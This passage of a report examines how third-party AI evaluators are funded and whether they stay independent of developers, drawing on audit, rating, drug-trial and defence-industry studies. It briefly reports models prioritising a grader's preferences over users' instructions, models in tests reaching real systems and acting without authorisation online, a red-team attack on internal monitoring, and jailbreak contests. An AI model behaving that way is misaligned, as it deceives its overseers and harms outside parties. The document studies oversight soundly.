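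Evaluators have published findings unfavorable to the developers that gave them access, which is the best reply to doubts about their independence. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research didn't adequately support its own conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to provide an early warning.

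Apollo has published awkward results too. Apollo Research reports that, in its joint work with OpenAI, models could increasingly prioritise a grader's presumed preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders as training progressed. These cases rule out the crudest charge, that developers let outsiders publish only praise.

Some findings that look damaging are harder to count as evidence of independence because they may also benefit the developer. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. NPR reported that the study had raised fears about AI building its own successors, but the estimate also gave investors evidence that Anthropic was moving very fast. METR's finding about the early-warning threshold is better evidence of independence, because it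 brought Anthropic no obvious commercial benefit.

Most of these examples also come from METR. They show that a nonprofit with other funders can criticise a developer that controls its access. They are much weaker evidence that a small firm could do the same if it needed the developer's next payment to cover salaries, and such firms have published no comparable series of critical reports.

The number of criticisms an evaluator publishes doesn't show how much it held back. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality combines discovering problems with reporting them, and the number published depends on both. Suppose one evaluator discovers 30% of serious problems and reports them all, while another discovers 60% and reports half. Both publish 30%, so readers who count the criticisms will think the two equally honest. Readers who don't know how many problems existed can't work out even that 30%.

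Criticism can also disappear for good reasons, since a developer that sees a draft may fix the problem. METR gave readers a way to tell such fixes from softened criticism when it reviewed the February report. It published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can follow the criticism from one version to the next. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists what METR saw in private, including five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Most outside evaluations appear only as a finished report or a paragraph in a system card.

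METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, provides direct evidence that some softening happens. In it, METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had influenced the process. Participants could leave silently, METR left out some unflattering claims, and it set a high bar for contesting redactions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and the concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part at all. But if a company had dropped out after seeing a bad result, the public might not have learned from the report that it had ever been involved.

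Someone with access to an evaluation's drafts could detect softened findings by comparing the drafts with the published version. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will be able to do this for the Transluce pilot. But if OpenAI had ruled out a subject before the contract began, or an evaluator had decided not to propose it for fear of losing access, the test would never have taken place and the committee would have no draft to compare.

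## What the finances of evaluators show about survival

An evaluator can risk a developer's goodwill only if it could keep paying its staff without that developer. Some evaluators rely on donations, while others rely on fees, investment or software sales. Most of the second group are trying to find customers beyond the few companies that train frontier models.

### Living on gifts

METR's accounts are the easiest to check because American charities have to file public tax returns. METR's 2024 return, as reported in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows that it took in $13.6 million, 99.7% from contributions and none from selling services. It spent $8.2 million and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending if donations had stopped.

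The return supports METR's statement that it doesn't sell evaluations to developers. It shows less about other ways METR might depend on them, because public copies of these returns omit donors' names. Charities also don't count donated services as revenue, so free use of developers' models probably wouldn't appear in the return.

METR's income has since grown quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in the coming year. In August 2026, it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, nearly five times the combined total of roughly $15 million. Donors may spread these commitments over several years, so the $71 million isn't annual income. Nobody can check the figure against a tax return yet, because the 2026 return isn't due until 2027.

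Some of this money pays for things that no single client would buy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the risk report on four developers and the release of Hawk, METR's software for running very large numbers of tests, which other evaluators can use for free. METR also hired researchers and gave some contractors full-time jobs, which makes it more capable but commits it to a larger salary bill even if its donors don't renew their funding.

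METR's rule on gifts used to be looser. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any gift "made by or at the direction of" a frontier company's employee. Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could still give the way rich donors often do, by putting money into a fund run by another charity and recommending that it go to METR.

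The stricter rule is expensive because METR turns away money from people at the AI companies it has to outbid for staff. Barnes said that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, because these companies were offering such high pay.

### Living on clients and investors

Irregular, the security firm that won Britain's early cyber contracts as Pattern Labs, has instead raised $80 million in funding. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that the firm started in 2023 and had 25 employees when it announced the funding. The article names OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government among its clients, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* adds Google DeepMind.

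Irregular (2025) put its annual revenue in the "millions". Calcalist and Sequoia, the firm's lead investor, gave no more exact figure. Both probably relied on the founders, so the three accounts amount to a single claim. That claim is unchecked because Irregular, as a private company, doesn't publish a tax return like METR's.

Investors' money lets a firm survive for a time without clients. If each of Irregular's 25 employees cost $400,000 a year, $80 million would cover them for eight years. A firm with that much money can turn down a bad contract, which weakens the hold-up problem. But investors expect the company to become worth many times what they put in, and a few million dollars a year from frontier developers won't achieve that. Sequoia expects the growth to come from ordinary businesses, most of which had barely begun to use AI agents when Sequoia invested.

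Apollo Research changed its legal form for a similar reason. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the charity that had housed it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It said demand for its evaluations was growing and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y, bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer, and still expects philanthropists to support some of its research.

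Apollo is also building a tool that monitors AI coding agents. It plans to sell the tool first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, and later to a broader market. Some of the first customers may therefore be developers whose models Apollo evaluates, and a developer annoyed by an evaluation could decline to buy the tool. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who may put the mission first, and would reserve two if the board grew to six. These directors could object to softening a report, but the others could outvote them where an ordinary majority decides. Apollo's public complaint in December about OpenAI's limits on its pilot is some evidence that the new structure hasn't stopped it from criticizing developers publicly.

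Gray Swan sells tests to governments and also runs contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to make AI agents ignore their safeguards. Through a contest, the company can use many attackers without keeping them all on salary between jobs.

Alice, an Israeli firm formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet. It now tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere by attacking them before release, and it helps companies that use models look for data leaks. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reported that Alice had raised $140 million, bringing its total funding to $280 million. The chief executive valued it at close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers gave figures between $700 million and $800 million. A valuation is an estimate of future profits, so even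 the lowest figure shows only that investors expect Alice to grow.

In the table, a dash marks a missing detail.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Known customers | Funding | Revenue | Ordinary business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | None among developers; small EU contract | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all gifts | No |
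| Irregular | Private company | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, British government | $80 million | "Millions" a year | Expected by its investor |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Frontier developers | Seed round, plus philanthropy | – | Planned, through its monitoring tool |
| Gray Swan | Private company | British government | – | – | – |
| Alice | Private company | Anthropic, Google, Cohere and other businesses | $280 million | – | Yes |

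Selling to ordinary businesses may keep an evaluator solvent without preserving its frontier work. These businesses pay mainly for tests of faults that would hurt them, such as data leaks. If that work pays better, the evaluator's best people will tend to move to it. The evaluator would still count as a survivor, but developers and governments would have fewer specialists to call on.

### Three clients or ten

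A longer client list can reduce a firm's risk of losing most of its revenue in one year. Suppose each client pays the same amount and has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. A firm with three clients loses more than half its revenue if at least two leave. The chance of that is 10.4%, made up of a 9.6% chance that exactly two leave (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) and a 0.8% chance that all three do. A firm with ten clients loses more than half its revenue only if at least six leave, and the chance of that is 0.6%.

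The difference grows over time. If each firm replaced its lost clients every January, the firm with three clients would have a 42% chance of at least one such year over five years, compared with about 3% for the firm with ten.

A firm that works only for frontier developers can't reach ten clients, because there aren't enough developers. Six equal clients would bring the yearly risk down to 1.7%. But if one client provides 60% of the revenue, the risk is 20% however many small clients the firm adds, because it depends only on whether the large client stays.

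Clients don't really leave independently, however. A new law might let developers satisfy regulators with their own tests, a state institute might start offering a similar test free, or a fall in technology shares might make every developer cut its budget in the same month. If there is also a 5% yearly chance of an event that drives all the clients away, the risk of losing more than half the revenue rises from 10.4% to 14.9% for the firm with three clients, and from 0.6% to 5.6% for the firm with ten. The second firm's risk grows about ninefold because extra clients protect it only against departures that have separate causes.

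During Irregular's tests in 2026, models from several developers reached real computer systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents by early August, and Google did so in September. Irregular acknowledged that one underlying problem linked the four developers' incidents, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). A single mistake therefore gave four separate customers a reason to leave. OpenAI said it would go on working closely with Irregular, so such a mistake need not drive all of them away. Developers may have been forgiving partly because few other firms could do the work.

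### Costs that small firms can't shrink

Security costs depend more on what an evaluator holds than on how large it is. A team of five with access to an unreleased model needs protection against the same thieves as a team of fifty. If adequate protection costs $500,000 a year, it takes 25% of annual revenue at a firm that brings in $2 million, and 2.5% at one that brings in $20 million. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive.

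Computing costs can be large too, since a single Irregular evaluation typically involves thousands of simulations. Developers often cover this cost by letting evaluators use their models for free, but a donor can pay instead. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for instance, lists a $600,000 grant for computing that it received in July 2026.

Evaluators also have to pay their specialists between model releases, and Irregular's evaluations usually take just 48 to 72 hours. If a specialist costs the firm $1,000 for each of 220 working days a year and clients pay for only 110 of them, the firm has to charge $2,000 a day to break even. In quiet months, a large security company can assign the specialist to another customer, and METR can have its staff do research that donors already fund. A small firm with neither option must charge more or let people go.

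Liability is the hardest of these costs to plan for. After the 2026 incidents, Irregular paused the evaluations involved, notified the affected organisations, added safeguards and began an audit, according to OpenAI (2026). This work takes staff time that no client is obviously paying for. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular and three of its clients whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, and none answered. It therefore isn't clear who would pay if a victim sued, and a developer could absorb a claim that would put a firm of 25 people out of business.

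Britain's AISI had a similar accident that July, when models it was testing took unauthorized actions on the internet. It also stopped the tests and investigated. But because AISI has a government budget and doesn't depend on contracts from developers, the accident was a greater threat to its reputation than to its survival.

The incidents may raise costs even for evaluators that were not involved. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside tests, including isolation, monitoring, password handling and the conditions for stopping a test. Tightening these is sensible, but if the stricter requirements become standard contract terms, every firm will have to meet them before it earns anything, and the smallest firms will find the expense hardest to bear.

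Clients' deadlines may also have contributed to the accident. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* relays a Bloomberg report that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed a configuration mistake and cited time pressure. If that pressure came from release dates, developers' schedules helped cause an accident that badly hurt their supplier.

### When somebody buys the tester

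A successful firm can also stop being an outside evaluator if a developer buys it. Promptfoo began in 2024 as a free, open-source tool for testing language models and grew into a commercial product (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, 2026). On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company, subject to the usual closing conditions, and would build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses run AI agents. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already trusted Promptfoo's tools. The price is undisclosed.

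OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo did little to reduce the supply of frontier safety evaluations, because Promptfoo mainly helped businesses test applications they had built on other companies' models. But it gave OpenAI control of a widely used tool for testing models, including its own. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, and outsiders can continue to use and adapt that code, but they can't as easily replace a team with no stake in which developer's model does best.

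Security companies are also entering the market. SentinelOne bought a stake in Alice, which sells to the same customers, in Alice's latest investment round. This adds to the supply of outside testing for now, because Alice remains a separate company and has more money to hire testers. A full takeover could reduce that supply if SentinelOne moved those testers to its own products.

Such takeovers were still uncommon in 2025. Kovacs, in the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported 426 cybersecurity mergers and acquisitions that year. Thirteen involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. Only some of those 13 would have been evaluators, and a rise of five deals could easily be chance.

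An evaluator's legal form affects whether it can be sold. METR has no shareholders, so its staff cannot get rich from a developer buying it. Irregular, Alice and now Apollo have investors who will eventually want a profit, and a sale is one of the main ways to get it. Frontier developers are among the most likely buyers because they have the money and already know the work, so the worry about OpenAI's reported interest in Goodfire applies to all three companies.

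### Who stands behind the donors

American charities often record the whole of a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it, so a collapse in revenue doesn't necessarily mean that a charity has lost a major donor or run out of money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the finances of AI safety groups, reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies ways of controlling untrustworthy AI systems, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood's assets of about $6.5 million would have covered more than two years of its $2.9 million in expenses. The organisation is still working, and in October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring that one of Redwood's staff had helped to carry out.

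The essay estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) directs 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety. Its totals need caution because it gives $336 million in one place as the organisation's spending on AI safety since 2017, and in another as its spending on all causes since 2011. Epoch AI's own list is firmer evidence of how much one recipient can rely on one donor. It shows at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

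The donor Coefficient Giving has personal ties to the developer Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these ties had influenced any grant.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the lead investor in Anthropic's first large funding round (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). According to the essay, he is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, which might look like favouritism, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score several times. The scores can't show whether SaferAI favours Anthropic, because nobody knows what it would have written with a different funder.

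METR has some such ties too. Its rule covers employees of frontier companies but not investors in them. METR thanks donors who followed recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. It also receives money from pooled funds. An employee who gave to such a fund without specifying a use wouldn't be directing money to METR, even if some of it ended up there.

These connections may soon involve far larger sums. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. If some of that money goes to groups that test AI models, those groups' budgets will rise and fall with the value of one of the companies they test.

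Philanthropy removes one important kind of dependence, because a donor with no stake in the company, unlike a client, has no interest in a mild report about the company's model. Donors are more likely to influence which subjects an evaluator can afford to study. METR has also reduced this influence by raising money from many sources, including the pooled donors of the Audacious Project. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) described a joint effort with RAND in which METR would study models acting on their own while RAND concentrated on misuse.

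But a single shock can hit many donors at once, just as it can hit many clients. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended about $32 million a year in grants for AI safety. Much of today's philanthropic money comes from technology fortunes, so a crash in AI shares could reduce donations, developers' testing budgets and investment in evaluation firms at the same time. An evaluator that drew a third of its income from each source would therefore be less financially secure than it looked.

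### The firms nobody counts

Almost everything known about evaluators' finances comes from organisations that raised money, won contracts or attracted a buyer. Firms that close often don't announce it. Suppose 20 small evaluators start up, eight survive, and only two of the 12 that close leave any public trace. Someone studying the field through news reports and websites would find ten firms and conclude that 80% had survived, when only 40% had.

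Coordinal Research, which made tools for AI safety work, is a rare exception. In May 2026 its founder published an account of its failure, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises. Coefficient Giving had turned down a $1 million request, and frontier developers had released features similar to Coordinal's own. The founder was living on savings between six-month grant rounds and described the field as having "effectively one big funder". Developers could do the work themselves and there were few other donors, so the failure is much as bargaining theory would predict. But this is one founder's explanation, and Coordinal built tools rather than testing models for developers.

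The prediction that evaluators tied to one developer close more often than others therefore remains untested. A fair test would start with every outside evaluator named in system cards from 2023 and 2024 and follow each one through company registers and tax filings, whether or not it made the news. The list would still miss contractors that developers didn't name, which may include the smallest and most dependent firms.

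## What studies in other industries show about who pays the examiner

The records of AI evaluators are too short and incomplete to show what happens when a company picks and pays its own examiner. Older industries have longer records, and researchers ran an experiment in one of them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The written safeguards were strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify any auditor who filed false readings.

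In practice a plant could shop for a lenient auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that an audit could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

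The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants that fell under this part of the rule in two industrial regions. They chose 233 at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 as they were.

| | Usual practice | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Source of the money | The plant | A central pool that the researchers raised |
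| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

When auditors are assigned at random, a plant can't replace a strict auditor and an auditor can't win work by being lenient. Paying auditors from a central pool stops the plant from tying the fee to the result. The fixed fee was high enough to cover real measurements plus a small profit. For the back-checks, engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor. The second-year bonuses left the average fee at 45,000 rupees but gave the most accurate half of auditors 50% more than the least accurate quarter.

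Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system. For dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of those plants over the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, while the engineers found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract the least attention.

Across all pollutants, the engineers found 55.7% of readings at these plants within the limits, while the auditors put the share 28.8 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23.4 points, to about five. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors signing up.

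The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research centre with which the researchers are affiliated. The dirtiest plants accounted for the fall, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant's emissions were more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they exceeded it by less than half. The size of the average fall is uncertain, since it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

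Nobody can say how much each component contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Reported pollution jumped under the new system just as the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, though something else may have changed at the same time. The checks may have helped too, since auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old system.

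Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without checks on their work, auditors can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with checks. Random assignment won't produce real measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the combined reforms, but it can't show that pooled funding would work by itself.

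In 2015 Gujarat adopted a version of the system across the state. Software now assigns auditors at random, and according to J-PAL the plants pay a fixed cost. The plants are paying for their own audits again, but they can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

Back-checks might work even better for AI than for factories. A second team could repeat a test under nearly identical conditions because a saved copy of a model stays the same, while a plant's emissions can change in ten days. But the team would need the developer's permission, whereas the Gujarat plants could not refuse a back-check. A plant that failed to submit an audit also risked losing its water and electricity, while a developer can usually release a model without any outside test.

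The auditors in Gujarat also had numerical limits to measure against, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre. AI evaluators have no settled limit for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Some specialties also have too few evaluators for random assignment to make much difference. Gujarat's regions had 42 audit firms in the first year, but if only two biosecurity teams were qualified, a developer would be fairly sure which one it would get.

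Having few clients weakens random checks too. If an auditor falsifies one reading at each of ten plants, and the engineers have a 20% chance of checking each reading, there is an 89% chance that they will check at least one. For an evaluator who falsifies one result for each of three clients, the chance is 49%. But there are so few frontier evaluations that a regulator with enough money and access could repeat all of them.

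The reform's politics may be the hardest part to copy. 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study, credits the reform partly to the court's involvement and partly to broad agreement among regulators, plants and auditors that the old system wasn't working.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Until July 1974, the rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its corporate bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this switch as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

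When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving them an average of $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

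S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is the most telling result, because a general change in S&P's methods should have affected other bonds too. The comparison with Moody's also rules out a general improvement in companies' finances. But S&P switched only once, so some other change at the agency could have affected the same bonds. The convergence also doesn't show which agency was right, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying.

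Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but defaulted just as often. This suggests their ratings were too generous. Investors partly corrected for this by paying less for these companies' bonds.

Changing who pays can replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against badly rated bonds, so they want high-yield bonds to have good ratings. A government that pays for AI evaluations might have similarly mixed motives if it also wanted to use the model.

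The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends charging bond issuers for their ratings. It points out that lower-rated bonds defaulted more often even in the mortgage markets behind the 2008 financial crisis. But ratings can put bonds in the right order and still all be too high. An investor choosing between two bonds may care mostly about the order, while a safety evaluation usually has to determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so a small bias in the developer's favor could change the result.

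A similar comparison of two AI evaluators, only one of them paid by the developer, would have far less evidence to draw on. Moody's and S&P rated many of the same bonds on comparable scales, and defaults eventually revealed mistakes. AI evaluators rarely test the same thing in the same way, and their mistakes may go unnoticed because a catastrophe that a model could have caused may never happen.

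The rating agencies also had many more clients than an AI evaluator can have, yet the bias still appeared where the fees were larger. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings of an agency paid by issuers with those of one paid by investors. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Both results fit Bolton and colleagues' prediction that agencies inflate ratings more for large customers.

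### Drug trials and their sponsors

Drug companies run or fund many of the studies of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compares such studies with ones that had other sponsors. (Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence.)

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harms, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether sponsored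 studies differed.

Sponsors weren't assigned to these studies at random, so the comparisons can't support the reviewers' claim that sponsorship "leads to" better results. If companies pay for large trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a drug works, while universities test more drugs that are unlikely to work, sponsored studies will succeed more often even without bias.

They also found that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate for other studies. This is hard to explain by companies picking promising drugs, which could make the results better but wouldn't make the conclusions fit those results less well. Only six papers made this comparison, so the finding deserves some caution.

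The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers allocated patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Medical Xpress (2017) lists less visible ways for a sponsor to influence a study, including how it frames the question and which favourable results it reports. For example, a company could compare its drug with too small a dose of a rival's, which could mislead doctors even if researchers ran the trial perfectly.

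This problem also applies to the scope of AI evaluations. Even if a checklist confirms that testers had enough time, the right version of the model and freedom to publish, the developer may have chosen a question to which it expected a reassuring answer.

The comparison is weaker in two other respects. Drug companies generally can't skip trials, because they need a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, but an AI developer can skip an outside evaluation. The review also groups trials that companies ran themselves with those that outsiders ran on company money, so it can't show how much hiring an outsider helps, which is what readers of system cards would most like to know.

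### Accountants and their most important clients

Research on accountants was more reassuring at first. DeAngelo argued that large audit firms would be more independent because no single client mattered much to them. Reynolds and Francis looked instead at the firms' local offices. The largest client of each of the five biggest American firms made up less than 0.2% of the firm's business, measured by clients' sales, but a typical client made up around 8% of its local office's business by a similar measure. Losing a big client could therefore cost local staff their jobs.

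They studied the 1996 accounts of 6,747 companies, audited by 499 offices. One test concerned the warning that an auditor must give if there is serious doubt that a company will survive the next year. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors warned about 224, and they were somewhat more likely to do so when the client was important to the office. (The statistical evidence for this fell just short of the usual standard.)

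The other test concerned accruals, the parts of reported profit that don't match the cash a company took in or paid out. Managers can use them to make a year look better or worse. Important clients had smaller accruals, which suggests that auditors gave them less room to manipulate their profits. This result was statistically much stronger than the first test's.

Reynolds and Francis attribute the strictness to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation. They cite research by Wilson and Grimlund on offices whose audits the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had judged deficient. Those offices had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than other offices of the same firm.

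However, the study measured clients' importance oddly. Fee data weren't available, so it used the logarithm of each client's sales as a share of the total of these logarithms for the audit office. Logarithms shrink differences so much that a company with sales of $1 billion counts only 1.5 times as much as one with $10 million. A client's importance therefore depended mainly on how few listed clients the office had. This makes the study a poor test of whether auditors favour very large clients, but more relevant to AI evaluators, who all have few clients.

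Later findings are mixed. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Li that also found stricter reporting on relatively large clients. But Lim (2016), in *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions*, repeated the analysis with newer data, an improved model of accruals, and the fees clients actually paid instead of the logarithm of their sales. Lim found that auditors gave higher-paying clients more leeway on accruals and were no more or less likely to warn that these clients might fail. Because Lim changed several things at once, the cause of the reversal is unclear, but I would put more weight on this result because actual fees are a better measure of financial dependence.

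Francis sent the original study to the SEC in September 2000, when the regulator was considering a contested proposal to stop auditors from selling consulting services to companies they audited. Francis's letter argued that there was no evidence that dependence on large clients made auditors lenient. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms in the study. The connection is worth knowing about, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

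The focus on local offices also makes sense for AI evaluation. Accenture as a whole doesn't depend on Anthropic, but the team that evaluates Anthropic's models might, and its managers could have the same worries as an audit partner with one big client. A large consulting company is therefore not necessarily more independent than a small specialist.

Liability is harder to apply to AI evaluators than to financial auditors. Investors who lose money can sue an auditor, cite written accounting standards and quantify their losses. AI evaluators have no comparable standards to violate if they miss a dangerous capability, and victims may have trouble showing that a better test would have prevented the harm.

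Some audits fail badly despite the threat of lawsuits. Arthur Andersen, another of the five firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its audits of the energy company Enron. An average over thousands of companies can look good even when one case is disastrous, and a frontier evaluation is meant to catch such cases.

### One buyer and fewer weapons makers

The research on auditors, ratings and drugs concerns who pays or how much a client matters, but none of it compares a market with few buyers to one with many. The American defence industry is an example of what can happen to suppliers when one customer dominates. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government, fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. The table shows the number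 of American suppliers for several types of weapon.

| Type | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Pentagon already dominated this market when there were 51 prime contractors, so its dominance alone can't explain the decline in their number. The defence budget, however, shrank with the end of the Cold War. Defence companies spent $10 billion to $11 billion a year on mergers and acquisitions during periods of falling budgets, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the attacks of September 2001. The Pentagon also blames cheap borrowing, which made takeovers easier, and the long gaps between new weapons programmes. A company that lost one competition often couldn't afford to keep its engineers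 until the next.

The buyer, the Defense Department, also encouraged the mergers. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) recounts a 1993 dinner, later known as "the last supper", at which Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry urged executives to combine their companies before the cuts arrived. Because buying was concentrated, one customer's decisions could reshape the whole industry. Many independent customers would probably not all have cut their orders at once and told their suppliers to merge.

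Carril and Duggan then estimated how the mergers changed contracts between 1985 and 2001, using the fact that each merger affected some product markets much more than others. When two companies that each held 10% of a market merged, the share of money in that market that the Pentagon awarded without competition or after a single bid rose by 7 percentage points. The share in cost-plus contracts, under which the government covers a supplier's costs and adds a fee, rose by 5 points.

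They found no significant rise in what the government paid. They attribute this to its power as a buyer, since a contractor that overcharges its main customer puts future orders at risk. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the results rather than measured it. Their contract data lack unit prices, and the merged companies may instead have become more efficient.

An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* shows that the number of prime contractors fell again between 2015 and 2022, and quotes a senior official on companies leaving the industry or refusing to enter it. Budget cuts can't explain this later decline. The Defense Department's spending on contracts rose from $273 billion in 2015 to $420 billion in 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* names several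 barriers to new companies. Some come from the product, such as the billions of dollars it takes to build a submarine yard, and others from the buyer, whose rules are expensive to follow and hard to understand.

AI evaluators face milder versions of the same pressures when they run short of work between models or a client tightens its security rules, though they usually wait months rather than years for new work.

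The defence evidence is less useful on independence, because a missile maker doesn't publish judgements about the Pentagon. The Pentagon relies on private companies to build its missiles, so it has to worry when the number of suppliers falls to three, whereas an AI developer whose outside evaluator closes can give the work to its own staff.

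## Rules and proposals that would change who pays or chooses

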